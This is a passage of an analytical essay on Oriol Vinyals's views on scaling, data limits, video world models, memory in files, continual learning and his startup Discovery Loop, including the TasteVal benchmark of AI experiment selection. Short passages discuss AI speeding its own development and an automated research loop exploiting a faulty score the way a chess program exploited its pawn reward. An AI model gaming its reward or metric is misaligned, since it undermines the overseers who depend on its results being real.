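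Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to test the formula. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from one trillion to five trillion parameters on the same data lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.014. This is a crude extrapolation, because the formula comes from far smaller models that use every parameter for every token. Still, with a predicted change this small, benchmark scores are a poor way to tell whether loss followed its predicted curve.

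As a co-lead of Gemini, Vinyals could see the training results, and it would be surprising if he had announced a drastic jump in pre-training after a disappointing run. His post is therefore decent evidence that something in pre-training went well. But it was also a congratulatory message, posted on a day when Google was promoting the model. In the official announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called it the best in the world for multimodal understanding, which covers images, sound and video as well as text. A short post without numbers, written by someone with a stake in the product, cannot establish why the model improved or how long such gains will last.

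### Limited data and an age of research

A month later, Vinyals's colleague Sebastian Borgeaud, a pre-training lead for Gemini 3 and the second-named author of the Chinchilla paper, gave more detail in an interview. The interview's description in Brapodd's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025) repeats Vinyals's explanation that the leap came from better pre-training and better post-training. It also describes a move from an era of "infinite data" to a data-limited one, in which choosing data and measuring its effects matter as much as having a lot of it.

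The Chinchilla rule assumes that compute is scarce and that a lab can always find more text. Once text is scarce, a lab with spare compute has to decide whether to enlarge the model, repeat its best data or produce synthetic data, and the rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is no longer enough to make that decision. Small test runs become more important because engineers need to know which data to include in the large run. At the NeurIPS session, gdymind noted, the Gemini team compared pre-training to a zero-sum game between types of data and mentioned efforts to automate data filtering.

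Borgeaud also said, in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, "We're not really building a model anymore," meaning that his team was building a whole system around the neural network. None of this contradicts Vinyals, who never said that the supply of data was unlimited, but it makes "no walls in sight" sound less like a promise about size. The gains could continue as long as researchers kept finding ways to get more from the same data.

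Sutskever gave his own view a week after the post, on 25 November, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said companies had loved scaling pre-training because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. In his view, the field was now going back to research, "just with big computers."

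He accepted, based on Twitter posts, that Gemini seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. He may well have had Vinyals's post in mind. But he said the data would eventually run out, and he doubted that a hundred times the scale would transform everything, though it would certainly make a difference. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

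Sutskever thought the missing part was generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thought current models were like the first student, but more extreme.

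Vinyals does not address this in his post. He wrote about how much Gemini had improved, while Sutskever was asking how much training it takes to become good at something. Gemini's higher score on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, is weak evidence against Sutskever's pessimism, but labs can also raise scores by training models on thousands of similar puzzles. The two differ most clearly over what counts as "scaling". Vinyals offered Gemini 3 as evidence that scaling was not over, but if its gains came mainly from better architecture and better-chosen data, Sutskever could fairly call that research rather than scaling.

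Their views on post-training were closer. Sutskever said labs reportedly already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training and got relatively little learning from each attempt. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model works through thousands of steps and receives one grade at the end. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token.

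Sutskever expected value functions to help. A value function estimates, partway through an attempt, whether it is going well, as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game. Vinyals saw lots of room for this kind of algorithmic progress. Beren adds that reinforcement learning still has no publicly accepted scaling law comparable to Chinchilla's, so a lab spending heavily on it is less able to predict the results.

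### Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4

Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that by early September 2026 Google had released four models in its smaller, cheaper Flash line in that time but no new flagship. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and Google was doing a large training run for Gemini 4. A delay is weak evidence of a wall, since a lab may hold back a model because of engineering trouble, a shortage of chips or a decision to focus on its successor.

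Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, at first to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 on an index that combines many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above the Flash line, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had come out over seven months earlier and scored 30.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 41, had already closed almost half of that gap. Google does not publish the sizes of these models, but a Flash model easily beat an older Pro model, which suggests that better methods account for much of the improvement. Argon also wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score may reflect longer thinking.

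Argon's score alone cannot show how much of the model's performance came from a larger training run and how much from better methods. AI might also have begun to speed up its own development, which would let Google improve its models faster without larger runs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) examined that possibility and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

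Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless AI's help was recent or had sped up only parts of the work. Improvements may also have become harder to find, so that Google needed the help just to maintain its earlier pace.

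## 2026: video, memory, learning from experience and automated research

Six months after his Gemini 3 post, Vinyals gave two long interviews around the time of Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The investor Jacob Effron interviewed him for the 22 May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. Logan Kilpatrick, a colleague at Google, interviewed him together with three other Gemini leaders, Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Koray Kavukcuoglu. Much of what Vinyals said was about what models could not yet do. Less than three months later, he left Google for a startup that aims to automate research.

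Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026) translates much of the Effron interview into Chinese, so it conveys Vinyals's arguments but not his exact words. The Transcript Desk, in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, edited the other conversation for readability and sometimes mixed up the speakers. A joke that Gemini was named after the speaker's own twins appears twice, attributed once to Vinyals and once to Shazeer.

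### What video could still teach

Vinyals told Effron that language models had, in a way, already distilled human writing into their parameters. Images and video hold a great deal of other knowledge. Gemini is already trained on them alongside text, and he now saw one kind of data helping with another, which he had hoped for but not quite seen in Gato. But he wasn't sure video had had its "GPT moment" yet.

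OpenAI's GPT models learned grammar, facts and some reasoning just by predicting the next token in raw text. A video equivalent would train on all the images and footage ever made, without any text, and come to understand the world about as well as a language model does. Vinyals called this one of the original dreams of deep learning and said he had probably not seen it happen.

His example was gravity. To predict the next frame well, a network trained on millions of clips of dropped cups and thrown balls has to capture that a falling object covers about 1.2 metres in the first half second and 4.9 metres in the first full second. That regularity may then exist somewhere in its parameters, but nothing connects it to the word "gravity" or to an equation. Captions supply the connection, but most of the world's video has no captions, so relying on them leaves labs with far less data.

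Vinyals suggested borrowing from older work on machine translation without paired sentences. In that work, a program learns how words relate within each language, then tries to line up the two patterns. A lab might similarly line up the concepts in a language model with those in a world model, which represents scenes and objects well enough to predict or simulate how they behave.

It would also need a way to tell whether this had worked. A model trained on any text can answer questions about gravity from that text, regardless of what it learned from video. Vinyals said that, as far as he knew, his team had not yet approached evaluation from this angle. As one indirect test, he proposed checking whether the model's internal representations could produce movement in some complex system.

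He described all this as early research that labs could not yet scale up, so he expected a new method to come first and scale to help only afterwards. He also wasn't sure the research was necessary, though he thought success would be huge.

The doubt about necessity makes sense, because ordinary training on mixed data had already achieved more than Vinyals expected. At I/O, Google introduced Omni, a model that can generate video and edit it on request. Vinyals recalled that objects in generated video often used to disappear when they turned. According to The Transcript Desk, he said the consistency of objects in newer video had emerged "simply by training at scale and mixing more data."

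Good-looking video is still weak evidence that a model understands physics well enough to act. A viewer won't notice if a generated cup is a centimetre out of place, but a robot relying on that prediction would miss the handle. Vinyals told Effron that even grasping an object takes very accurate vision, touch and force, and that labs don't yet have the touch data.

### Memory in files

Memory was the next gap. Z Finance's summary of the interview describes it as a possible new paradigm after reasoning, in which a model would remember a user, a project and its own past experience from one conversation to the next. Vinyals preferred to store these memories in files the model can consult rather than train separate weights for each user. According to the podcast's notes, his reason was that files are more practical "at serving scale".

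The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to The Next Web. If each of them had a private copy of a model the size of Chinchilla, at one byte per parameter, Google would need to store about 67 billion gigabytes. A megabyte of notes for each user, enough for a long novel, would take less than a million gigabytes in total.

Separate weights for each user would also slow down generation. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. One read can serve a hundred users who share a model, but a hundred private models would need a hundred reads.

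A lab can reduce both costs by storing only a small set of changes to the shared parameters for each user. However, changes trained for one model will not work with the next, so the lab would have to retrain every user's changes whenever it released a new model. Vinyals complained in 2022 about throwing old weights away, and here the lab would throw away a set of changes for every user. A text file works with any model that can read it, and the user can also read it and delete any errors.

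Files also have weaknesses. The model has to find the right note and ignore the others. Kilpatrick complained at I/O about models that mention a friend's birthday party in answer to an unrelated question. Notes also store facts better than skills, so a page of advice about StarCraft doesn't replace practice.

A speaker in the I/O conversation favoured the same approach, looking forward to a model that improves through experience "without necessarily needing to update its weights", by adding to some kind of knowledge base. The speaker said that examples of this already worked, but not well enough for everyone to choose to turn the feature on. The Transcript Desk attributes these remarks to Kavukcuoglu, but the speaker was more likely Vinyals, because the remarks begin by agreeing with predictions that Kavukcuoglu and Dean had just made, and Vinyals described the same idea to Effron.

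Kilpatrick then wondered whether a model might run by itself for 30 days by the next I/O. Vinyals replied that this would take "memory systems, continual learning, and better hardware". At 100 tokens a second, a model would write about 260 million tokens in 30 days. If it could take in two million tokens at once, that would cover less than 1% of its output, so it would need a way to select what to keep. Vinyals therefore expected memory to require both new methods and more computing, and he did not suggest that a larger model would be enough.

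### Learning new rules

According to Z Finance's summary, Vinyals also wants post-training to produce a model that can learn new rules, adapt to a new environment and improve with experience, more than he wants a champion at mathematics or programming. He considers these abilities closer to intelligence than a score on any one kind of task.

If chess were changed so that knights moved three squares forward instead of two, a person would read the rule and adjust within a game or two. A program trained only on ordinary chess might keep defending against moves that are no longer legal. To train a model to learn new rules quickly, a lab could generate thousands of games with different rules and reward the model for playing well soon after it reads each rulebook.

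According to Unsupervised Learning's notes, Vinyals thinks language models are "data-limited in a way that game-playing RL [reinforcement learning] never was". AlphaStar could get more experience by playing another match, but a language model needs problems whose answers someone or something can check. It learns equally little from problems it always solves and problems it never solves, so the useful ones run out as it improves.

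Vinyals was encouraged that training on narrow fields such as mathematics and code carried over surprisingly well to other tasks. If that continues, labs won't need a reliable reward for every human skill. His remarks suggest he expected scaling up reinforcement learning to help by giving models more practice, but thought researchers would still have to invent better training algorithms and more varied tasks.

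He regarded continual learning as the most important missing capability. He told Effron that if today's models had appeared seven years earlier, many people would have said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. But the models did not learn from real experience after their training ended. Size alone cannot fix this, because a larger model with fixed parameters has the same limitation. Files are a partial solution, since they let a model's behaviour change without changing its parameters.

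Rich Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" Vinyals discussed in 2022, wants a more thorough solution. He co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents whose networks keep learning from their own experience. The usual objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task can overwrite parameters the network needs for old ones. Sutton considers this "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

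He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because they think the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture. Vinyals was more hopeful. He told Effron that world models could create practice scenes for robots, although how well such practice would carry over to real robots was still a very open question. Sutton's approach could give a model lasting skills as well as facts, an advantage over notes. But a model that learned something different from each user would incur the serving costs that led Vinyals to prefer files.

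### Leaving Google to automate research

According to The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu said at I/O that current models "aren't actually that much bigger" than those of three or four years before, even though they could do much more. This fits poorly with Kellogg's guess that Gemini 3 had grown severalfold, although Kavukcuoglu gave no figures and may have meant the parameters a model uses for each token. If he was right, much of Gemini's improvement came from better methods, and a lab could advance faster by finding them more quickly. Vinyals told Effron that he was already working quite actively on models that reprogram and improve themselves.

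On 5 August 2026 Vinyals left Google with Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose). Fortune (2026) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was a founding investor and would supply cloud computing. Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, had recruited Vinyals 13 years earlier. In a farewell post quoted by The Next Web, Vinyals wrote that Dean was now "challenging me to take the next leap."

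On its website, Discovery Loop describes research as a loop in which somebody proposes an experiment, runs it, examines the results and tries again. The company wants AI to run the whole loop, with thousands of experiments in parallel. It plans to start with machine-learning research and use the results to improve its own systems, then move on to goals such as better medicines and cheaper solar power.

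Vinyals's comments were more cautious than the website. In the founders' interview with Wired, quoted by The Next Web, he said the company would focus on "how these models come up with new ideas to try," and that this was "not something that currently they're super strong at." Le hoped the work might produce "a different transformer architecture". Vinyals had discussed whether AI would need one in a 2021 interview with TWIML AI.

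### Spending compute on ideas

The Chinchilla rule applies within a single training run. Discovery Loop uses compute for many smaller runs to find changes that will make later large runs more efficient.

Suppose a lab tests a thousand ideas, each on a training run a thousandth the size of its main one. Together, the tests use as much compute as the main run. If ten of the ideas each let the lab reach the same loss with 3% less compute, and the savings compound, the lab needs about 26% less compute in total. If it trained only one more model of the same size, it would save less compute than the tests used. But if its next model would otherwise take ten times the compute of the main run, it would save 2.6 times what the tests used.

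The calculation's weak point is its assumption that ideas that help a small model also help a large one. Vinyals warned in 2022 that researchers might have to build an enormous model with a new design to learn whether the design helped on hard problems. If so, researchers relying on small-scale tests would reject some good ideas and accept some bad ones.

An automated loop also needs measurable outcomes, because no person judges which version is better after each experiment. A single measurement is often not enough. Suppose ten of the thousand ideas are good and always pass the test, while each of the 990 useless ones has a 5% chance of passing by luck. About 50 useless ideas will then pass, so only about one in six of the ideas that pass will be good. Retesting those 60 or so leaves two or three useless ideas alongside the ten good ones, so about 80% of the remaining ideas are good.

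An automated research loop can't correct a faulty score through repetition. It would exploit the score just as Vinyals's imaginary chess program exploited its pawn reward, only faster. Machine learning is a sensible place to start automating research because a computer can measure loss on unseen text easily and soon after training. A new medicine has to be judged by patients' health, which may take years to measure however many computers the company has.

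According to the website, the approach will be able to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes". But measuring outcomes can be a large part of the problem. At I/O, Vinyals had called evaluation "incredibly hard", even for Gemini, because test questions can leak into the training data and users may not agree with a metric.

Dean reported in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion by 2 December and had 43 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company did not disclose its valuation. Its investors included Yann LeCun, who had said during the Gato dispute that AI still lacked some fundamental concepts.

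Dean also wrote that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, roughly 40 a day since August, but he did not say how many led to improvements. He said the company's productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. These are early claims by a chief executive who is recruiting, so they show that the system runs but not yet how well it finds ideas.

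### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one of the skills that the plan depends on, using eight new machine-learning tasks with no published solutions, in areas such as choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested described experiments and interpreted the results. The same second model always wrote and ran the code, so the comparison did not depend on programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

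They also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding model and budget but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reached the best expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 had a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the bottom of that range is better than the best expert. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

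That is good evidence that AI can already run useful research loops on small problems with quick, clear scores. It doesn't show that a whole lab will speed up, and Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its own research that same month. The models' final scores also improved much more slowly than their efficiency at reaching a good result. The scores doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

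Jaffe and Sherburn then had an AI model judge the originality of 540 submissions from the tested models. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined existing methods and a few changed the structure of one. None included a structural component new to the literature. This agrees with what Vinyals told Wired, but none of the human experts' submissions included one either. Of those, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% changed the structure of one. A task with a clear score and 40 hours of computing may not require an invention.

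Models did look weaker than people at accounting for luck in their results. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A company running thousands of experiments would need to build such checks into its system.

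Models also did worse without a score to follow. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

TasteVal allowed only one experiment at a time, so each could build on the last. Discovery Loop aims to run thousands at once, but when experiments start together, the results of one can't inform the design of another. Running a thousand experiments in ten rounds of a hundred takes the same compute as running them all in one round, but lets the system change direction nine times. Running everything at once saves time only if the system can propose many different and promising ideas at the start, and Vinyals had said models were not yet very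 good at this.
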